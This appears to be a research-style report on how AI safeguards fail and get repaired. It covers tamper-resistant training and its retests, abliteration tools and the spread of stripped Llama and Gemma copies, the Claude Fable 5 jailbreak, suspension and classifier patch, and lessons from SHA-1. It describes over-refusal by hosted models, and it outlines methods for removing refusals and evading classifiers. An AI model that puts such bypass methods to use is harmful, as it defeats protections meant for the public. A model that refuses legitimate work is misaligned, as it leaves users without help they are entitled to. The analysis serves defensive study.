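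TAR held up better, at 26% on one set and 62% on another. The results on the third set, HarmBench, are inconsistent. TAR's rate without an attack was 29%, although the paper's summary puts starting rates below 10%. With the attack, the rate is 33% in one table and 77% in another, apparently for the same test. Kuo and colleagues also counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. This overstates what one attempt achieves, though ten well-chosen variants recovered 85% of the full rate on average.

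*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar result for a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Attacks that involved no training substantially raised the model's rate of harmful answers. Self-destruction depends on the attacker taking a training step, so this kind of defense does little against such attacks.

Kuo and colleagues propose a repair called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Abliteration edits a model to suppress its refusals without further training, and ART adds this edit to the attacks that developers simulate before release. Developers can combine ART with TAR or SEAM. It reduced the success rates of the attacks in the study by 10% to 20%, so many of them would still succeed. Like earlier defenses, ART adds one more known attack to the loss.

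### What a defender can still claim

Qi and colleagues suggest safe ratings as an example of how to make honest claims. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is enough, and nobody has to claim that the safe is unbreakable. A developer making a similar claim about a model would have to specify the kinds of attack, the amount of training, and the loss of ability that counts as a success for the defender.

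The most common claim for these defenses is that they delay attackers, but the length of the delay is uncertain. According to Hossain and colleagues, a review by Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result confirmed by outside testers was several hundred. Casper and colleagues themselves write that attackers have consistently undone state-of-the-art fine-tuning and unlearning defenses within dozens of steps. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defenses they tested delay the attacker. But in most of their runs, harmfulness rose over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, and the study was not designed to find the shortest successful attack.

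TAR made some attacks more expensive by making them unreliable, so an attacker might need several attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds one time in five, eleven attempts give a better than 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.91). Eleven attempts multiply the attacker's computing bill by eleven, which is a serious obstacle only if a single attempt is already expensive. The extra expense also disappears once somebody publishes settings that work every time or shares the altered model.

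Lost capability helps the defender when an attack causes it, but much of the loss in these studies occurred before any attack. The TAR model that Hossain and colleagues tested and the Zephyr model with VAA were already weaker at release, for every user. A developer who accepts this loss makes the model less attractive to honest users too, and an attacker who finds it too weak can choose another model.

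Tamper-resistant training is best supported as a defense against weaker adversaries and accidental damage. People who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes often damage its safeguards accidentally. Hossain and colleagues tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defenses against it. Booster lowered the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but did much less on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned defenses left every score at 0.82 or higher. A company could use such a defense to help keep safeguards in place in its customers' projects, as long as nobody relies on it to stop a determined attacker.

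New defenses keep appearing. *Fool's Gold* (August 2026) proposes to deceive people who try to remove a model's safeguards. Unlike most earlier work, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) examines whether a developer can keep a released model from later acquiring a chosen capability, even from clean data the developer has never seen. None of the retests described here covers either defense. TAR's reputation lasted about four months, until the first retest in December 2024, so it is too early to rely on either of them.

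## Stripped copies of Llama and Gemma: how removal methods spread

Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them so that the model stops refusing requests. Since 2024, people have shared both the methods for doing this and the altered models, so most people who want an open-weight model without refusals can download one instead of altering it themselves.

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, reported that removing a model's safeguards now takes little work. According to their report, carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Financial Times used a free program to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal poison. A stripped version of Google's Gemma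 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code to steal credit card details.

The program's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that he had stripped Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, but the article offers no independent check of this. If he is right, Gemma 4's refusals lasted no more than 90 minutes against someone who was ready for them. That figure covers the whole time from the model's release to the first stripped copy, while the ten minutes covers only the work of stripping a model that had been public for more than a year.

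The article doesn't report refusal rates or scores for general ability, or assess whether the harmful answers were correct, so it doesn't show how useful the altered models were. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) did measure compliance, and found that twenty modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

Llama and Gemma had ordinary refusal training, as most open-weight models do, rather than a tamper-resistant safeguard such as TAR. Their quick failure is therefore evidence about the safeguard most open-weight models have, but not about how long TAR would last outside a laboratory.

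### From a finding to a paid service

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused a request. They described this in a blog post and then in a paper that June. Other people could use the finding almost at once. *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (Labonne, 2024) linked to working code on 13 June.

About 17 months later, in November 2025, Weidmann's program made it possible to strip a model this way with a single command. Until then, a person had to understand something of the model's internals and work with code. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of stripped models and the software built on them, found no models made with the program in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of the new stripped models that month.

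The program mostly saved people the trouble of learning how to remove safety training. Money had not been the main obstacle. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using technology available in 2024.

Paid access followed within ten months. Around the end of August 2026, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released weeks earlier. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes it as the startup's latest model, so earlier paid versions probably existed. Venice.ai also sells access to a model stripped with Weidmann's program. Customers of either company don't need technical skill or a computer that can run the model.

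For this method, the sequence took a few weeks at most from published finding to shared code, 17 months to a packaged program, and ten months or less to a paid service. Other methods had gone through some of these steps earlier. *Malla* (2024), which studied malicious AI services and first appeared in January of that year, had already found vendors building on uncensored models.

The packaged program added little or nothing to A(t), the set of available attacks. The method had been in that set since June 2024, so a released model's safeguard was about as strong against the best attack after November 2025 as before. However, the program let more people carry out the attack. A developer who judged a release acceptable because few people had the expertise to remove its safeguards could have been right in 2024 and wrong by the end of 2025, even if no one had discovered anything new about the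 model.

### Counting the copies

Most stripped models are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026), an NPR report, compares the number of abliterated models on the site in two different years. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a later figure, based on three labels uploaders use for models without safeguards.

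*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the broadest definition, counting any model without proper safeguards, including base models that had never been trained to refuse. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads, although no safeguards had been removed from it.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2024 | Abliterated models | About 600 |
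| WXXI News | 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |
| Sokhansanj | To 2025 | Repositories that match a list of keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | To 2025 | Models without safeguards, however they came about | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Newly stripped models | 3,471 |
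| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| The Irish Times | Late 2025 to May 2026 | Models made with Weidmann's program, by his count | Over 3,500 |

Only the first two rows, which show a tenfold rise, are roughly comparable. The other rows differ mostly because their definitions differ. Weidmann's 3,500 is close to 10a Labs' 3,471 by coincidence, since the 10a Labs figure covers every method over more than two years. The survey's figures imply that people had made only about 800 new models with Weidmann's program by early March 2026. His count may include compressed copies, or uploads that the survey missed or that came later.

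According to 10a Labs, people produced about 89 new stripped models a month in the 22 months before the program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The program accounted for 54% of production in early 2026. That leaves roughly 155 a month from other or unidentified methods, well above the earlier rate, so the program probably does not explain the whole increase. All of these figures are approximate, because an AI model sorted the repositories for the survey and nobody checked a sample by hand.

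One person's stripped models reach many others through compressed copies. A stripped model is often too large for a home computer until somebody compresses it, and people other than the original producer usually do this. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. Others made about 1,800 copies from one producer's 192 models. The survey found no sign that producers coordinate with the people who compress their models. The people making copies take whatever is public, and some accept requests. These copies can remain after a hosting site removes the original.

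### Who wants a model that doesn't refuse

Weidmann says that people have downloaded models made with his program 13 million times. Over about six months, that is roughly 2 million downloads a month across thousands of models, while Casper and colleagues reported 3 million a month for gpt-oss-120b alone. The gap was wider in September 2024, when one uncensored copy of Llama 2 had 1,257 downloads a month and Meta's own chat version had 627,494, according to *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024). Those figures cover only one uncensored copy and predate the packaged program by more than a year.

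A download also doesn't necessarily mean a new user. Sokhansanj points out that someone may download a model again each time they run it on a new cloud computer, and Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out copies that people share elsewhere or use through a paid service.

Many users have ordinary reasons for wanting fewer refusals. Security testers need to imitate attackers, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Gizmodo reports that after Anthropic released its hosted model Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Abliteration seems to be targeting developers with similar complaints.

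Hugging Face had the same problem during an attack on its systems in July 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the safeguards of American models got in the way of the company's defense. The Stack adds that the security team switched to GLM 5.2, which it ran on the company's own machines, to analyze more than 17,000 log entries. The company complained that the American safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". This is good evidence that over-refusal hinders defenders and that they benefit from a model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for stripping models, because GLM 5.2 was an ordinary open-weight model with its safeguards in place.

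Some "uncensored" models keep most of their refusals. In *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), Multiverse Computing offers versions of two open-weight models that answer fully on topics the originals restrict, for uses such as research and journalism. It says it left the refusals of harmful requests unchanged. If that is correct, a search for "uncensored" will find models that are no more willing than the originals to help with a crime.

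Weidmann told NPR that AI models are tools, much like search engines, and that a very small set of companies should not decide what everyone may ask. He also worries that only the powerful will have unrestricted models. His argument is about whether people should be free to strip models, and the risk from those who want help with a crime remains either way. Even Arditi, whose research made the method possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

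Paid services restore some of the control that developers lose when they publish model weights. Abliteration says its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and as the operator, it could add further limits or close an account. But SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. The company would therefore struggle to tell a security tester from a criminal posing as one.

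### Evidence of misuse

The clearest signs of harmful intent come from software built on stripped models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, a site for sharing program code. It classed 411 of them (25%) as malicious by design, for purposes such as hacking, fraud and writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Publishing a malicious application does not mean that anyone has used it successfully, and most of these projects seem obscure. The whole collection had about 11,600 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, an average of about seven per application.

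New applications also became more common before Weidmann's program existed. Their number rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, which 10a Labs links to Ollama, a program that makes models easy to install and run. An easy way to run stripped models apparently mattered more to application developers than a growing choice of models.

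Lin and colleagues found more direct evidence of criminal use. They examined 188 AI applications from public directories and found 52 that ran on uncensored models, a term they defined broadly. Some offered sexual role-play, and others helped with hacking or malicious code. On three underground forums, they found 32 listings about such models, and experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal services. The sexual material that people generated with these models included material about children, which is harmful even if nobody takes any further step.

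The evidence on violence, fraud and break-ins is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended Weidmann's program to a person planning scam calls. Neither account shows that an attack or fraud followed. None of these studies traces a particular attack, fraud or break-in to a stripped model, or estimates how many would not have happened without one.

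Such a study would be hard to do, because investigators may never learn which model a suspect used on a private computer. Even when they find out, the suspect might have managed with a search engine or a hosted chatbot instead. WXXI News notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that stripped models do little harm.

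Attackers also target people who download stripped models. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five malicious model collections that the security site Malspark found on Hugging Face, at least four of which had names advertising a model without refusals. Two of the five contained a Windows trojan, which is malware disguised as a useful program. The other three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five, but one of the files was still available through Ollama's online library, where it had 173 downloads.

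## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a hosted model suspended, patched and restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, on 9 June 2026. It switched the model off three days later because of a US government order, which followed a report that researchers had found a way past the model's safeguard. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with a changed safeguard. Meta and Google had no comparable remedy for the copies of Llama and Gemma that had been stripped of their safeguards.

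### Three days online, nineteen days off

Anthropic launched one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was open to everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 handed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers) to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of early sessions involved no such handover.

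Before the launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic wrote at the time that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

Researchers at Amazon found a narrower method. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and issued an export-control order. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals, including those on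 Anthropic's staff, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. A briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* rounds down the length of the ban, while Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, counts 19 days until the order was lifted. The order was lifted after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned after 19.

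The patch was a retrained classifier, a separate program that blocks harmful requests. Anthropic reports that it stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, a figure that covers only that technique. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. Anthropic also says that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Poireault's source for this is Anthropic, so it is secondhand evidence of CAISI's view. If it is accurate, government testers thought highly of the same safeguards whose bypass had led to the order.

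Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and the press accounts rely on its posts for the details. Its comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report, so it is weaker evidence about whether the same technique would have worked for harder tasks, although Anthropic maintains that the bypass produced nothing specific to its strongest models.

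### A safeguard outside the weights

Fable 5's classifiers extend the method in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The developers start with a constitution, a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. An AI model uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers of both kinds. The developers add translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, then train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. To adjust what the system blocks, they can edit the rules, generate new samples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model's weights.

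Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier prototype, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of its classifier-guarded system online for a week and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It deliberately left the classifiers unchanged, so for that week a hosted system was a fixed defense, like the twelve that Nasr and colleagues retested later that year. For the first five days, no one got answers to all eight questions. In the last two, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, the 339 people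 who had passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours on it. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker wouldn't have that help, but might have more than a week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor and reports two weaknesses in the earlier system. Attackers could split a harmful request across harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier that saw only the answer would miss it. Both tricks tended to make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one attack lowered its accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and another lowered it to 49%. But the size of the loss varied, so attackers could probably find versions that weakened the model less.

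The researchers' remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its request. Because this took more computation, they later added a first check called a linear probe, which needs little computation. The probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful from a weighted sum of the internal activations the main model already produces as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The final version needed roughly a fortieth of the exchange classifier's extra computation.

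Paid testers attacked each version. In the table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got harmful detail on more than five of eight questions about weapons. The last column gives the share of real users' requests that each version refused or would have refused.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
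| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are too small to establish that it is the strongest. If it had been exactly as vulnerable as the version before it, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would have found one or none about 48% of the time by chance. Compared with the oldest system in the table, that chance is still about 12%. (Both figures treat the discoveries as independent.)

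Testers in the paid program spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. No one in the program had found one for the previous version either, but expert testers outside it later found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Learning from a reported break

Anthropic could patch Fable 5 quickly partly because the classifiers were separate from the model, and partly because every request went through systems that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. This central control also made the suspension possible. A new classifier applies to every user as soon as the provider installs it, including users who would prefer the old one, whereas cryptographers who replace a broken algorithm have to wait for other people to install the new one.

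A provider also has to learn when its safeguards have been broken. Anthropic required all traffic to Fable 5, even from business customers, to be kept for 30 days so that it could look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. But the Amazon finding came from outside researchers, and the government's order did not include specific details of the security concern. Anthropic did not open a program for outsiders to submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5, or announce a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock, until after the episode.

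One example of an attack can be enough to start building a defense. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave the defender one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each type, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers trained a classifier on these imitations and on harmless requests, and measured the average effect on three language models.

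The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants the defender had not seen. Much of this drop came from the imitations. The average success rate over both kinds of test was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full set.

The smaller improvement on unseen variants matters more in practice, because an attacker whose method stops working will probably alter it. A factor of 15 would reduce a 60% success rate to 4%, and an attacker could still succeed at that rate by trying repeatedly. But each attempt gives a hosted provider a chance to notice the account and close it. Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance and did not have people study the new classifier for ways around it. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the defender responds may design attacks to exploit that response.

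A provider can loosen a safeguard in the same way. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained the classifier. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced handovers on biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. In September, Anthropic announced the next model in *Made with Fable 5.1* and promised programmers about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Less than three months after the order, customers could ask the new model directly for most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get.

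Commercial pressure also affects monitoring. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible business customers use the model without data retention until a new system is ready to store the records on the customers' own infrastructure. For those customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the records it had described in June as a basis for finding and fixing jailbreaks. A provider's ability to change a safeguard therefore protects the public only as long as the provider chooses to use it for that purpose.

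### Counting the days of exposure

A simple model shows how much patching could be worth. Suppose a safeguard that is working lasts M days on average before somebody breaks it, and people use the model for T days. A fixed safeguard works until the first break and is open to attack from then on, so it is open for about T − M days. A hosted provider patches each break after D days, and the safeguard then works for another M days on average. Over a long period, the safeguard is open for a share D / (M + D) of the time, or

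T × D / (M + D) days in all.

With two breaks a year, M is about 183 days, and with five years of use, T is about 1,826 days. The fixed safeguard works for the first half year and stays broken for the remaining four and a half years. The hosted safeguard, patched ten days after each break, is broken for a total of 1,826 × 10 / 193, or about 95 days. This result depends heavily on the patch time.

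| Time from break to patch | Days open in five years |
|---|---|
| 1 day | About 10 |
| 10 days | About 95 |
| 30 days | About 260 |
| 90 days | About 600 |
| Never (fixed safeguard) | About 1,640 |

The figure of two breaks a year is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that breaks come at random, that each one defeats the whole safeguard, that every patch works, and that exposure is counted from when attackers first have the method, not from when the provider hears about it. Using the same M for both models favors the fixed safeguard, because people with the weights can use attacks that a hosted provider rules out. If Weidmann removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes, as he claims, M was close to zero for that model, and it would be unprotected for nearly all of the five years.

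The Fable 5 episode doesn't give a precise value for D, because Anthropic has not published when the new classifier was ready and the 19 days before the model's return included discussions with the government. But the public could have used the bypass for only about three days, because the model was offline while Anthropic prepared the patch. A provider can end the exposure before it has a fix by taking the model offline, but this also cuts off everyone who uses the model for other purposes.

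Most breaks would not justify that. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily other people can obtain the method. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Countermeasures for less serious breaks would presumably come later, so a realistic model would have a different D for each level of severity.

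### Breaks that nobody reports and patches that fail

A provider can't patch a break that it doesn't know about. Suppose that one break in five never comes to its attention and that it patches the others in ten days. An unnoticed break then occurs about once in every 2.5 years of working protection, and the safeguard stays open afterwards. Over five years, the safeguard works for an expected

2.5 × (1 − e^(−4.8/2.5)) ≈ 2.1 years,

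where 4.8 is the five years minus the time lost to breaks that the provider did patch. Total exposure rises from 95 days to almost three years. The comparison is a little unfair to the hosted model, because a secret method is available only to the people who know it, and a later patch might block it by accident. Still, finding breaks may matter more than patching them quickly. Reducing the patch time from ten days to one would save about 85 days, while missing one break in five adds more than two and a half years.

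Patches can also fail. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents take turns attacking and repairing software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent submitted new code. This is much weaker evidence against patching than it looks, because the attacker also won if the repair stopped the program from building or working properly, the rounds followed on from one another, and the researchers reviewed only five in detail. The attacker could also read each repair, whereas someone attacking a hosted model can't inspect its classifier.

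In the same study, at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18%) after the defender had stopped the original one. Some of these intervals covered unfinished repairs, and all involved AI agents repairing software, not retrained classifiers. Still, the result shows why a tester should try more than the attack that prompted a patch. Anthropic's figure of over 99% comes from a test of only the technique that prompted its patch, so it doesn't show how well the new classifier handles variations on that technique.

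Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm or where an attacker needs long access to the model. If one answer is enough to cause serious harm, even a fast and complete patch can come too late, because the provider can't take back the answer.

Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run the model without its classifiers and try to train away its refusals, as people do with open-weight models. The classifiers account for much of the difference between Fable 5 and the restricted version, Mythos 5, so the thief would start with something close to Mythos 5.

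Distillation is a slower way to copy some of a model's abilities, but it doesn't require a break-in. Anthropic reports that distillers often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1 it blocked one publicly documented technique, at first only for new API accounts. Patching the original model doesn't change copies that others have already trained.

Suspending one model also does not remove an ability that other models share. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. The order left those models available, so an attacker who wanted only that kind of help could have switched to one of them. Anthropic does not specify how Kimi K2.7 is distributed. If its weights are public, even an order covering all of these models would have left existing copies running on people's own machines.

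## SHA-1 and the post-quantum candidates: how cryptography replaces what breaks

Cryptographers regularly replace algorithms that already run on other people's machines, where no provider can switch them off. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made SHA-1 a standard in 1995 and plans to retire it completely by the end of 2030. Replacing it has been slow but has mostly worked. A model developer might hope to retire a weak safeguard in the same way.

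### What a hash function does

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-1's hashes are 160 bits long. Someone who digitally signs a contract signs its hash, and anyone can check the signature by hashing the contract again.

There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash. Two files with the same hash are called a collision, and signatures are safe only as long as nobody can find one. A fraudster who had a harmless contract and a ruinous one with the same hash could get the first signed and attach the signature to the second.

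The slow way to find a collision is to hash files at random until two of them match. For a hash of n bits, this takes about

√(π/2) × 2^(n/2)

computations, or roughly 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1. Cryptographers count any faster method as an attack, even if nobody can afford to run it. They can therefore call an algorithm broken years before anyone comes to harm.

### The warning from 2005

*Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (Wang, Yin and Yu, 2005) described a method that needed fewer than 2⁶⁹ computations, about 2,000 times fewer than random search but still far too many to carry out. In *SHA-1 Broken*, the security writer Bruce Schneier nevertheless considered SHA-1 finished for digital signatures, though not for uses in which collisions don't matter. Later that year, in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* (2005), he repeated a saying he had heard was from the US National Security Agency,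 "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." The inequality for released weights expresses the same idea.

In 2006 NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010, and in 2011 it deprecated the algorithm for new signatures. Meanwhile, the estimated number of computations needed for an attack kept falling, to 2⁶¹ by 2013. Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015), in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, then found a collision in the algorithm's inner function after ten days on 64 graphics processors. They projected that a collision in SHA-1 itself, which they had not yet produced, would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing time. In 2012, Schneier had forecast about $700,000 for 2015.

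An industry group had been considering a proposal to let certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for longer. Because of the new price, the proposal was soon withdrawn. According to SecurityWeek, the authorities stopped issuing these certificates on 1 January 2017, and the browser makers Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also took steps to move away from SHA-1. Karpman (2018), in *Finding collisions for SHA-1*, dates the first full collision to 15 January 2017, two weeks later.

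*The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented two PDF documents with different contents and the same SHA-1 hash. Finding the collision took about 2⁶³·¹ computations, roughly four times the 2013 estimate. On the project's website, Stevens, Karpman and colleagues compare this to running 110 graphics processors for a year. A random search would have needed 12 million processors for the same time.

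The industry had more than eleven years of warning after the theoretical attack, but much of it did little to replace SHA-1 for most of that time. Stevens and colleagues blame this partly on the belief that a real collision was impractical. When they published, Git, a system for tracking changes to code, still used SHA-1, and up to 10% of credit card payment systems still relied on SHA-1 certificates. NIST did not announce a final date for phasing out SHA-1 until December 2022. That date is 31 December 2030, 25 years after the first attack.

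Attackers may also know of weaknesses that haven't been made public. In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that spread through a forged signature on a Windows update. Its makers had used a secret attack on MD5, an older relative of SHA-1. But MD5 collisions had been publicly known to be possible for eight years, so anyone still accepting MD5 signatures had been warned.

SHA-1 was known to be weak from 2005, but nobody published a collision until 2017. Safeguards in model weights have rarely had such a warning period. For most of them, the first public sign of weakness has been a working attack. An attack on SHA-1 could be 2,000 times faster than random search and still be impractical, because random search took so much computation. The attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR were ordinary fine-tuning, which people could run on the day they read about it.

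### What an algorithm needs in order to be replaceable

*Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015) advises designers of internet protocols to assume that every algorithm will eventually become obsolete. It defines algorithm agility as a protocol's ability to move easily from one set of algorithms to a better one over time. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a NIST white paper, extends the idea to software, hardware and whole organizations, and adds that the change must preserve security and ongoing operations.

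Agility in this sense has several parts, and a downloaded model lacks most of them.

| Part | Cryptographic system | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm identifiers | Each message or connection indicates which algorithm it uses, so the other side can refuse it | The file may carry a version number, but nobody else has to accept it |
| Negotiation | Both sides settle on the best algorithm they share | One person picks the version |
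| Update channel | Vendors send out new software | The developer can publish a new version |
| Retirement timetable | A standards body sets a date, and products lose their approved status | The developer can announce a date, but the file keeps working |
| Users who want the update | Most do, if nothing stops working | Honest users may; people who want harmful answers don't |

When a browser connects to a website, the two negotiate by comparing the algorithms they support and choosing one. An attacker on the line may tamper with this exchange so that they settle on a weak algorithm, which is called a downgrade attack. Protocol designers therefore protect the exchange against tampering, and either side can refuse an algorithm it considers too weak. The equivalent attack on a downloaded model is to keep using the old file, which the attacker can do alone because there is no second party to refuse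 it.

Agility is hard to achieve even when everybody wants security. According to Housley, people support flawed algorithms "for far too long" because they are afraid of breaking connections. Triple DES, an encryption algorithm, was introduced in 1999 as a stopgap. A better successor existed by 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024. Barker and colleagues note that web browsers supported another weak algorithm, RC4, until Andrei Popov led an effort to end its use. Some browsers now warn visitors when a site uses a disallowed algorithm, which embarrasses operators into replacing it.

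A developer who publishes a better-protected version of a model should expect honest users to adopt it just as slowly, and attackers not to adopt it at all. Updates work properly only when the person running the model is also the person at risk, as with prompt injection.

### How often new designs fail

Housley writes that algorithms rarely fail without warning, and Barker and colleagues repeat this ten years later. This seems a fair description of algorithms in wide use, but cryptographers' designs often fail, as about half of the entries in a recent competition have.

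The competition concerns public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key algorithms in use today, so NIST asked for replacements, posted 69 complete submissions in 2017, and invited anyone to attack them. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts how many had been broken by November 2023.

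| Group | Submissions | Known to be broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
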